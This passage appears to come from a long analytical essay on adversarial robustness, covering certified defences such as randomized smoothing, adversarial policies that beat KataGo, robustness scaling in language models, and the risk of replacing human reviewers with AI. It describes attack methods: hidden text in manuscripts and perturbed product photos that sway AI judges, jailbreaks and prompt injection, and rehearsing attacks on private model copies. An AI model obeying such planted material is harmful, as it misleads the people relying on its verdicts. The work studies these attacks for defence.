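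LipNeXt's certificates involve no chance of error and take only one pass through the network to produce. On ImageNet, it has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, and an ordinary accuracy of 57.0%. A second version, trained for a radius of 1, has a certified accuracy of 22.4%, up from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz model, but its ordinary accuracy is only 41.0%. On CIFAR-10, using computer-generated training pictures, LipNeXt reaches a certified accuracy of 81.7% at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. A radius of 36/255 is small, allowing an attacker to change one colour value by 36 steps, or every value in a 224-by-224 photograph by less than a tenth of a step.

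### Taking a vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier, even one whose weights are secret. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel value, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. This procedure is a new classifier, and the certificate applies to it rather than to the original.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move a picture to change the result of the vote. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma). Suppose "cat" gets a share p of the votes. If an attacker moves the picture, all its noisy copies move with it, but the new copies fall largely in the same region as the old ones, which limits how many votes can change. For two labels, the proof goes as follows:

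1. The proof uses only p and σ, so it has to allow for the classifier that would help the attacker most.
2. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. It answers "cat" on the near side and "dog" on the far side, so the move carries copies towards "dog" as quickly as possible.
3. Along the line of the move, the noise is an ordinary bell curve. If a share p of the copies is on the near side, the boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original picture. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve to the point with a share p of the curve below it.
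4. "Cat" keeps its majority until the altered picture reaches the boundary.

The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p and σ alone.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and 99% of the copies get the label "cat", the radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. An attacker who changes a single value would have to move it by more than 148 steps out of 255 to exceed this radius. But an attacker can also change all 150,528 values in a photograph by 2 steps each, which gives an ℓ2 distance of 388 × 2/255, or about 3.04, more than five times the radius. This attack may fail, but the certificate does not rule it out.

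The system also has to estimate p, because it cannot classify every possible noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to choose the label and another 100,000 to estimate its share of the votes. They then lowered the estimate enough to keep the chance of issuing a false certificate at or below 0.1%.

This caution limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If the true share were 99.993%, all 100,000 copies would still agree about once in a thousand tries, so the radius must be calculated from a share no higher than that. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, which gives a radius of 0.95. Ten times as many copies would raise it only to about 1.09. Reaching 3.04 at this noise level would take more than 10³⁴ copies.

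The alternative is to add more noise. With σ = 1, a vote of 99.9% is enough for a radius of 3.04, but the typical change to a pixel is then as large as the difference between black and white. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy pictures to prepare them for this, but the ordinary accuracy of their ImageNet classifier still fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1.

### The best certified accuracies

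The largest improvement since 2019 came from removing the noise before classifying each copy. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) paired an existing diffusion model, which had learned to clean up noisy pictures, with an existing ordinary classifier. *DensePure* (2022) cleaned each noisy copy up to 40 times with fresh randomness and took a vote among the results.

Researchers in 2025 tried to keep this accuracy with less computation, or to fix the cleaning step's mistakes. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trained a single network to classify noisy pictures directly. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, noticed that the cleaned pictures still differ from real ones. They searched for the noise that made the cleaned pictures most confusing to the classifier,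 and trained it on those pictures. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, chose a separate noise level for each picture.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii.

| | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| *DensePure*, 2022 | 77.8% | 67.0% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, January 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | Not given |
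| Hedayatnia and colleagues, September 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| Sun and colleagues, December 2025 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% | Not given |
| Hu and colleagues, January 2026 | Not given | 22.4% | Not given | Not given |

Certified accuracy has hardly risen since 2022. Hedayatnia and colleagues have the highest figure at a radius of 3.0, but they tested only 100 photographs, so each of their figures could easily be off by eight or nine points. They also used a smaller classifier than DensePure did. *Robust Representation Consistency Model* reran DensePure with a smaller classifier and fewer votes. DensePure's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was then 64.6%, and certifying one photograph took 52 minutes. The paper's own network came within a point of that accuracy and took under two minutes per photograph.

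Most rows of the table also overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because researchers picked the best noise level for each radius. Anyone deploying a system has to choose the noise level before knowing how strong an attacker will be. A system with little noise cannot certify large radii, and one with a lot of noise gets more ordinary pictures wrong. Sun and colleagues address this with a second network that sets the noise level for each picture. Because an attacker could try to fool this network too, they smooth it as well and use the smaller of the two certified radii.

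Their single system covers the whole range, but the gain is modest. A diffusion-based system with a fixed noise level of 0.5 did better at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 (64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%, compared with 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6%). Choosing the noise was an advantage only at 2.0, where the fixed system can certify nothing.

### Dimension, computing cost and the choice of budget

Zhang and colleagues let most of their attacks change each value by up to 8 steps. In a 224-by-224 photograph, that can add up to an ℓ2 distance of 12.2, about four times the largest radius in the table. A radius of 3.0 covers a change of just under 2 steps to every value. Even for this much fainter change, the best published method gives a correct and certified answer on fewer than a third of ImageNet photographs. The best adversarially trained model got 62% right under attacks of 4 steps, but without a proof that other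 attacks of that size would fail.

Higher resolution does not close this gap. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger picture of the same scene can tolerate more noise. If a picture has four times as many pixels in each direction, averaging each block of 16 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter, so the system can add four times as much noise and certify four times the radius. But changing every pixel value by one step also produces four times the ℓ2 distance in the larger picture, so the certificate still covers the same number of steps per pixel.

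Certificates are also slow to compute. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet photograph on a graphics card of the time, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 copies without a certificate. Certification usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 passes through the network, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). Lin, Mazumder and colleagues instead estimate the effect of noise from a linear approximation of the network, and report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. The certificate then relies on the approximation as well as on the vote, and an attacker would look for a network that behaves very differently from its linear approximation.

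Zargarbashi and colleagues openly accept a weaker guarantee to reduce computation. They use a set of pictures to calibrate a quick test, such as whether the model's confidence exceeds some threshold, which then replaces the computationally intensive certificate. At a radius of 0.14, the test approved 56% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 70% for full smoothing, and the whole process took 51 passes per photograph instead of 2,000.

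The guarantee is that at most 5% of the time, on average over future inputs, the system will approve an answer that an attacker has changed. It does not cover each individual picture. It also assumes that the pictures, before any attack, come from the same source as the calibration pictures. That may be reasonable for a camera on a factory line, but a seller who chooses both the photograph and the perturbation can pick a photograph on which the quick test fails.

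Every certificate also covers only changes within its budget, which is a poor measure of what people notice. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.58 does not cover a tilted photograph or a sticker on a stop sign. An attacker who exceeds the budget can obtain a certificate for the wrong answer if the altered picture is far enough inside the region the model labels wrongly.

### Certificates for text

Words are discrete, so Gaussian noise can't be added to them directly. Smoothing methods for text instead remove or replace words at random and take a vote over the model's outputs on the altered texts. The amount of change the guarantee covers is usually measured in words rather than as a distance.

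Suppose a classifier labels many copies of a 20-word review, each keeping only five words chosen at random, and the label with the most votes wins. If an attacker replaces one word, that word appears in a quarter of the copies. The other copies stay the same, so at most 25% of the votes can change, and a label with more than 75% of the votes keeps its majority whichever word the attacker replaces. If the attacker can replace two words, 45% of the copies may contain at least one of them, and the label needs about 95% of the votes. With three words the share is 60%, so even a unanimous vote doesn't guarantee that the label will keep its majority.

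Certifying against inserted words involves a different calculation from certifying against replaced words. If an attacker adds three words to a text, deleting those words restores the original. As Zargarbashi and colleagues explain, protecting a system against insertions therefore requires certifying the text it receives against deletions.

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) developed certificates for language models against changes that preserve meaning, such as swapping words for synonyms. They argue that earlier methods certified too little and needed too much sampling, partly because some of the random copies of the input no longer meant the same thing. They group the copies by meaning, filter out the unsuitable ones, and report stronger certificates with less computation. But a certificate against synonym swaps does not cover added sentences, such as an instruction hidden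 in a court filing.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) offers certificates against jailbreaks. The method keeps the developer's standing instructions intact and randomly removes parts of the user's query. The proof assumes that the attack is confined to the query. This is reasonable when a user attacks a chatbot, but not when the attack is a prompt injection in an email or web page that the chatbot reads.

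Counting votes also requires deciding which answers count as the same. This is easy for a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list, but a chatbot may word its reply differently every time. A system can sort replies into "refused" and "complied" and certify that result, but this leaves the content of the reply unprotected. For example, an attacker could change what a summary says while the model still complies with the request to write it.

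Certificates are easier to apply when a language model does a narrow job. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) smooths a system that looks for break-ins to computer networks by adding noise to measurements of the traffic. Under transferred attacks, the system's measured robustness was higher than its certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of this gap exists because measured robustness excludes inputs that the system misclassified before any attack. The tests were a check on the method, since measured robustness clearly below certified accuracy would have suggested an error.

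### Vision-language models and agents

Certificates for vision-language models are much less developed than those for image classifiers. Hu and colleagues note that attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input, has no straightforward Lipschitz bound. They designed LipNeXt without attention and left training on large collections of captioned pictures to future work. A certified image encoder would help by limiting how far a seller's perturbation could move a watch's embedding towards that of a Rolex. The shopper would still need a proof that the rest of the model gives the same recommendation for every embedding within that limit.

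Smoothing avoids this difficulty because it treats the whole model as a black box. A shop could show an assistant 10,000 noisy copies of the product photographs for two watches, ask each time which is the better buy, and certify the majority answer. If each query cost one cent, one recommendation would cost $100. The certificate would apply only to that question about those two watches, and its radius would probably be far too small to cover the perturbations that have fooled commercial models.

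The problem is harder for agents because they make many decisions, and the chances of error add up. If each of 50 certificates has a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 5%. An attacker may also control several of an agent's inputs, such as a product photograph and the description beside it, and would need only one input that the certificates do not cover.

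*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) provides guarantees for agents that call software tools, which it describes as the first for language generation. They cover attackers who tamper with a limited amount of the model's training data. A company could use such a guarantee to show that a few poisoned examples had not changed which tool its agent calls. The guarantee does not cover a seller who alters a photograph after training.

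## Whether more capable systems are harder to fool

Developers would have less need for adversarial training and certificates if systems became robust simply by getting better at their work. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues against this hope. The reasoning behind the hope is that a system that does a task at least as well as people may have learned to represent the task at least as well as they do, and so should be no easier to fool.

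### Average and worst-case performance

The hope is about mistakes that people would not make, so testing it requires comparing the system with people. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) propose a way to do this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They imagine an all-knowing observer who can hand any of the system's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The system is "human-robust" if the observer can never find a moment when that person would reliably do much better, on purpose and without hindsight.

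A system can be far better than people on average and still be easy to fool. Suppose a game-playing program blunders in one position out of a million. If it makes 150 decisions per game, it will blunder in about one ordinary game in 6,700, and its record will look nearly perfect. But an opponent who knows how to reach one of those positions can win every time. Measuring worst-case performance therefore requires an opponent who searches for failures, since results against ordinary opponents measure only average performance. The hope is that improving average performance will eventually fix worst-case performance too.

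### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling its last liberty, the last empty point next to it.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

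In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It is trained solely to win against an opponent, and the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any player.

The adversary started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires querying the network for its scores, but not seeing its weights. The adversary would have learned little by always playing the strongest version, so the researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo. As the adversary started to win, they moved it to stronger versions and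 then let KataGo search more before each move.

The researchers' first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. They then gave KataGo a fixed rule against such passes, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. When they trained a new adversary against the patched version, it exploited a completely different weakness. They estimated that training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

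| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

FAR.AI's essay reports that the attack has a 76% win rate against KataGo at ten million visits per move. In a 50-game match, that would be 38 wins instead of 36, and a sample that small leaves the true rate uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way. KataGo takes over an hour per move at this setting, even on a powerful home computer, so more search is not a practical defence.

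The adversary is a bad Go player. Human amateurs beat it, although they would have no chance against KataGo.

### Why a person can see the danger

The adversary carries out the attack in plain view. It builds a small, weak group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, which researchers call a cyclic group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to it. KataGo can usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before KataGo loses the ring.

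Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur taking over from KataGo could avoid the loss almost every time. A person can follow the ring around the board, count its liberties and see that the group inside has few of its own. This works for a ring of any shape or size. KataGo's creator, David Wu, has suggested that its network instead learned to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on larger groups. Self-play may not have corrected the error because KataGo's only opponent shared it and so was unlikely to attack a ring.

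Search helps only partly, because it relies on the same network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes positions in which KataGo still missed the right move after a billion visits.

People can carry out the attack as well as see it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat almost anyone.

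Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. In the deciding game, he had five hours and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits his victory to avoiding fights and holding territory. Shin needed the two extra stones to win with ordinary Go, whereas Pelrine could give KataGo nine stones and still win because he knew where to attack.

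*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay from 2023, draws the conclusion in its title from games like these. Someone who still believes in the hope could agree and say that KataGo had not really overtaken people. But then the hope is of little use to anyone choosing a system, because a system's ordinary record would not show whether it had overtaken people in this stricter sense. Professionals and enthusiasts had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

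### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began a mild form of adversarial training by starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then increased the adversary's training by about half. The adversary won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring of stones.

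Tseng and colleagues tested this repair on later versions of KataGo and tried two repairs of their own. The last column of the table compares the computing power used to train each adversary with that used to train its opponent. (They estimate the cost of the original attack at 10%, lower than the earlier figure, because they put KataGo's training cost higher.)

| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's share of computing power |
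|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, unrepaired | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more of this training | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New program based on a transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The May 2024 version had even trained on positions from the adversaries that beat its predecessor. One of those adversaries, which used no ring, got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly in a position where a rule against repetition then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games, but only with KataGo limited to 512 visits.

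In the nine-round repair, each new version of KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trained against that version. KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against more than 95% of the time, but the next adversary usually found another way to win. The attacks differed mostly in the ring's size and position and the stones inside it. People would barely notice these differences and would find every attack about equally easy to handle, but what KataGo learned about one ring did not carry over smoothly to the next.

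The transformer was a test of Wu's idea that the weakness came from convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods. It played at the level of top professionals but still lost to the ring. Its figure of 467% is high because the program had far less training than KataGo, and because the total for its adversary includes all the training of the original adversary it was adapted from. The adaptation alone took less computing power than training the program.

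These repairs did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary against the nine-round version, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. They found that learning to resist any fixed attack took little computing power, and that finding new attacks took 18 times as much. A faster way of finding attacks might therefore make a full repair possible.

A later design seems to help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers so that the network could combine local detail with information from the whole board. On 24 recorded games by the original adversary, this lowered the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But repaired versions of KataGo had also done well against the original adversary and still lost to new ones. The networks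 in this comparison had learned from human games, which suggests that self-play is not the only cause of the weakness.

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. It reports that adversarial training cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. After that training, even a retrained attacker made 96% fewer successful attacks on the original weak point, but it found a new one.

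### Larger language models

Go programs do one thing, and greater capability may be more likely to bring robustness in systems with broader knowledge. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (FAR.AI, 2024) tested whether larger language models are more robust. Without safety training, larger models were only sometimes harder to attack. Adversarial training made models of all sizes more robust. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power, and they often coped better with a kind of attack that their training had not included.

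The study also compared how much computing power attackers and defenders need. At the model sizes tested, attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computing power. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker needs 1.4 times as much computing power to offset each doubling by the defender. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times as much as at the start, and the attacker only about 29 times as much. However, the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, the advantage would eventually disappear, but the study does not show that this will happen.

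A larger model can take more computation to attack without being much harder to fool. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, and found that attacks on larger versions took more computation, but that robustness did not increase as much. If an attack took 1,000 attempts on both the smallest and the largest version, it would need roughly 14 times as much computation on the largest, because each attempt would need that much more. The extra computation would deter an attacker with little money, but not one who expects to gain more than the attack costs.

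The leading commercial models of 2026 are far more capable than any of these, but when Jia and colleagues tested five of them in August, altered photographs misled all five more than half the time.

### Longer reasoning

A model can also use more computing power when it answers, by reasoning for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested the effect of this on the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks. Longer reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attack success rate fell towards zero.

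Longer reasoning did not reliably help the model resist harmful requests when it was debatable whether its rules forbade an answer. An attacker could also target the reasoning itself, for instance by getting the model to cut it short.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but only if attackers could not see the reasoning. If they could, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This might happen because each extra step is another chance to reveal something the attacker wants. If each step has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial solution, because attackers can sometimes extract it, and a model that uses software tools while it reasons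 may act on a bad step before it reaches a conclusion.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust. In its account, a model can follow its safety instructions on an attacked input only if the input is similar enough to its training data for the model to interpret it properly. Adversarial training and a tighter limit on how much the attacker can change the input both bring attacked inputs closer to the training data. In the paper's experiments with white-box attacks on images, less robust models began to benefit from extra reasoning once this limit was tight enough. This may explain why GPT-5.5 gained nothing from high reasoning effort against Nie and colleagues' altered pictures.

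### Whether robustness lags, keeps pace or catches up

FAR.AI's essay compares how quickly robustness and ordinary capability improve as systems grow. The gap between them widens if robustness improves more slowly, stays the same if both improve at the same rate, and closes if robustness improves faster.

The invented numbers below show what this would mean for a company using such a system. In this example, each tenfold increase in training halves the system's errors on ordinary inputs and reduces its errors under attack by a tenth, a half or three quarters, depending on the scenario.

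| | At the start | After 1,000 times more training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on ordinary inputs | 10% | 1.25% |
| Errors under attack, if robustness lags | 80% | 58% |
| Errors under attack, if it keeps pace | 80% | 10% |
| Errors under attack, if it catches up | 80% | 1.25% |

If robustness improves more slowly than capability, the company may be worse off than it looks. As ordinary errors become rare, it will have good reason to trust the system with more work, even though most attacks still succeed.

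The unrepaired KataGo was far better than people at Go and still lost almost every game to the adversary. In the repaired versions, robustness seems closer to keeping pace with capability. Between June 2022 and May 2024, the total computing power spent on training KataGo nearly doubled. Training a successful adversary came to require about 65% more computing power, and its win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits fell from 97% to 75%. But by then KataGo was also training on cyclic positions, so general improvement cannot explain all of the change. Adversarially trained image classifiers have also become more robust with size, though slowly and with large amounts of computing power.

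The best evidence that defenders can catch up with attackers is that attackers' advantage shrinks as adversarially trained language models get larger, and that longer reasoning can reduce the success rate of some attacks to near zero. Longer reasoning helps most when a model already has some robustness. Capability seems to make deliberate defences work better, but there is little evidence that it can replace them.

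FAR.AI's essay estimated in March 2023 that there was a 20% chance of solving the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of solving it afterwards and a 35% chance of never solving it. "Solved" meant only that attackers could not in practice cause a catastrophe, so sellers might still fool shopping assistants. These are personal estimates, but the essay argues that a solution may come late because by then more money would depend on it and AI could do some of the research. Cryptography is an encouraging precedent, because codebreakers defeated ciphers for centuries before designers produced some that have withstood decades of attack.

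It is uncertain how far the results from Go apply elsewhere. Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without adaptation, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, and people have used the method by hand against several more. Researchers at DeepMind also trained an opponent that beat a copy of their own program AlphaZero. Go should be one of the easier settings in which to make a system robust. An attacker can choose from only a few hundred legal moves, whereas someone altering a photograph can change 150,528 values. A Go program can also resist attack without losing ordinary skill.

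However, all these programs learned in similar ways, and other methods, such as training against a varied population of opponents, might work better. The adversary could also practise without limit against a frozen copy, while a company can update its model and watch for suspicious queries. Nobody can tell KataGo to count the liberties of a ring, advice that a human beginner understands at once. Language models can read a warning, but when Tomazini and colleagues told four of them to disregard hidden recommendations in manuscripts, the recommendations still changed most of their verdicts.

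## The argument that replacing human judgement with AI creates a new weakness

When a company gives AI a job that people used to do, it replaces human weaknesses with those of AI. An AI reviewer doesn't take bribes or get tired. The argument that this replacement also creates a new weakness has five premises.

1. AI workers judge material that comes from people with an interest in the verdict.
2. This material can sway the AI while a person who looks at it sees nothing wrong.
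3. An attacker can rehearse in private until something works, then repeat it against every copy of the model.
4. As AI takes over, fewer people look at the material, and those who do see an ordinary input and a confident answer.
5. People will rely on AI before anyone makes it robust.

If all five are true, one person could corrupt many decisions at once, and nobody might notice for a long time. The argument holds even if AI makes no more mistakes than people do. An AI reviewer could outperform human reviewers on every ordinary paper and still have this weakness, much as KataGo could beat any professional at ordinary Go but lose to a bad player who knew where to attack.

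### Material from interested parties

Much work that calls for judgement consists of assessing people who want a particular answer. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. The applicant, borrower or supplier may have written some of what the AI read.

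One can object that AI does little of this work so far. The title of The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises Anthropic's February 2026 findings on how people use AI agents. A programmer's agent works largely on the programmer's own code, and the programmer doesn't want to fool it. Hale's *Over half of firms are still holding off using AI for recruitment* (September 2026) reported continuing reluctance in a field where every document comes from someone with a stake in the decision. OECD figures quoted by the World Economic Forum show that only 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, though this was up from 8.7% in 2023. Those firms may include some that only use AI to draft emails.

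Peer review has changed much faster. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey in which more than half of researchers said they had used AI tools while reviewing. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. It tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people and built a system around GPT-5 that reviewed all 22,977 eligible papers in less than a day. Every paper also had at least two human reviews, so AI was adding to human judgement rather than replacing it. But the example shows how a surge in submissions can push an institution to delegate work to AI.

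The premise also partly applies to coding agents, because they read documentation and web pages written by strangers. Some models paid for a licence key after reading the fake library site. The premise is true of a large and growing part of AI labour, though probably not of most of it yet.

### Whether attackers need anything so subtle

The altered watch photographs and the white text in manuscripts are evidence that material can influence a model without looking wrong to a person. Critics of this research mostly accept that, but doubt that real attackers would bother to use such methods.

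Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that attackers can have simpler options than designing patterns to fool a classifier. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could spend days designing stickers, which might fail in different light or on a different car. Or they could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which works from every angle and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Strong winds sometimes knock signs down too, so carmakers have to build cars that cope with missing signs anyway. Similarly, an impostor who has to get past both a face-recognition camera and a human guard would do better with a good prosthetic disguise, which could fool both, than with patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

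Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that an attacker could exploit only with a change people could not distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. In many cases, a subtle change would help the attacker by making the attack easier to deny or letting it go on longer, but a more obvious change would also work.

Studies of computer security also suggest that adversarial attacks on AI systems are uncommon outside research. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who brought together industry and academic researchers and could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack. They summed up the general view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*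 (2026) explains why such attacks are difficult against software that detects network break-ins. Outsiders can't see the detector's gradients or send it test queries, and they can't change one measurement of their traffic without affecting others. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" attacks and found that some would not have given a criminal what they wanted. Academics had carried out others without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to.

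But an attacker can search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker could make random changes to a file and keep whichever worked best, a strategy much like the study's own gradient attack. The program that reworded abstracts to get better reviews from AI reviewers also worked by trial and error, for about $1 a paper. Hidden text doesn't require a search. The objection is therefore much stronger against altered pixels than against altered documents.

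How much an attacker gains from subtlety also depends on what the AI is for. Zhang and colleagues agree that stickers and other crude methods often achieve the same thing as a faint perturbation, but they argue that this changes when people treat a model as an authority. A conspiracy theorist who wants an assistant to call the moon landing photograph a fake needs the photograph next to that answer to look real, because visible tampering would give readers a reason to doubt the answer. Posting the lie without the assistant would be easier, but the lie would then lack the assistant's authority. A seller has a different reason to be subtle. Someone may inspect the product photograph after a complaint, and a faint perturbation lets the seller claim that it was an ordinary picture.

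Gilmer and colleagues could not have tested their argument on such assistants in 2018, but their question is still worth asking about any particular system: what is the attacker's easiest option? In a shop, it may still be posting fake customer reviews.

### One success repeated against every copy

Gilmer and colleagues point out that camouflage and disguises fool people too, and that the idea of an adversarial example is not specific to machine learning. People can also be greedy or frightened in ways that software is not. An organisation that replaces a thousand human reviewers with AI might well reduce the total number of bad decisions.

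Besides the number of bad decisions, it matters whether reviewers all make the same ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudster sends the same forged document to 1,000 reviewers, and that a typical forgery has a 5% chance of fooling any given reviewer. The reviewers could be people who make mistakes independently, or copies of one model that always give the same answer.

| | 1,000 independent reviewers | 1,000 identical copies |
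|---|---|---|
| Average number who accept the forgery | 50 | 50 |
| Usual result of one attempt | Between 30 and 70 accept it | Nobody accepts it (95% of attempts) |
| Chance that all 1,000 accept it | About 1 in 10¹³⁰¹ | 1 in 20 |

If each of 1,000 reviewers has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that they all fail is effectively zero (0.05 to the power of 1,000) when they are independent, but still 5% when they are copies of one another.

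The averages in the table are equal only if the fraudster sends out the first forgery they make. If they can test forgeries on a private copy of the model, they can keep trying until one works, which takes 20 attempts on average, and send out only that one. All 1,000 copies then accept it, so the average number of errors rises from 50 to 1,000. With independent human reviewers, the fraudster would learn almost nothing about the other 999 by practising on one.

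An attacker who can try repeatedly can succeed with a fairly unreliable method. In Zhang and colleagues' larger tests of false identities and explicit pictures, the lowest success rate was 22%. If each try is independent, a method that works 22% of the time fails ten times in a row with probability 0.78¹⁰, or about 8%, so it succeeds at least once about 92% of the time. But if the method always works on 22% of pictures and never on the rest, ten tries with the same picture still succeed only 22% of the time, and the attacker has to start from different pictures.

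The table simplifies how both human and AI reviewers behave. One convincing phishing email can fool thousands of people, and a corrupt manager can give instructions to a whole department. Copies of a model don't always agree. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of two AI recruitment platforms published in July 2026, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Companies also use different models and give them different instructions. When someone discovers a trick, a developer can update every copy at once, which nobody can do with a thousand people.

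Random variation in scores does little to protect against manipulation. If a change to a CV raises its average score by ten points, it does so at every company that uses the algorithm, even though individual scores vary. An update helps only after someone has noticed the trick, and it must also block variations of the trick, which KataGo's repairs did not.

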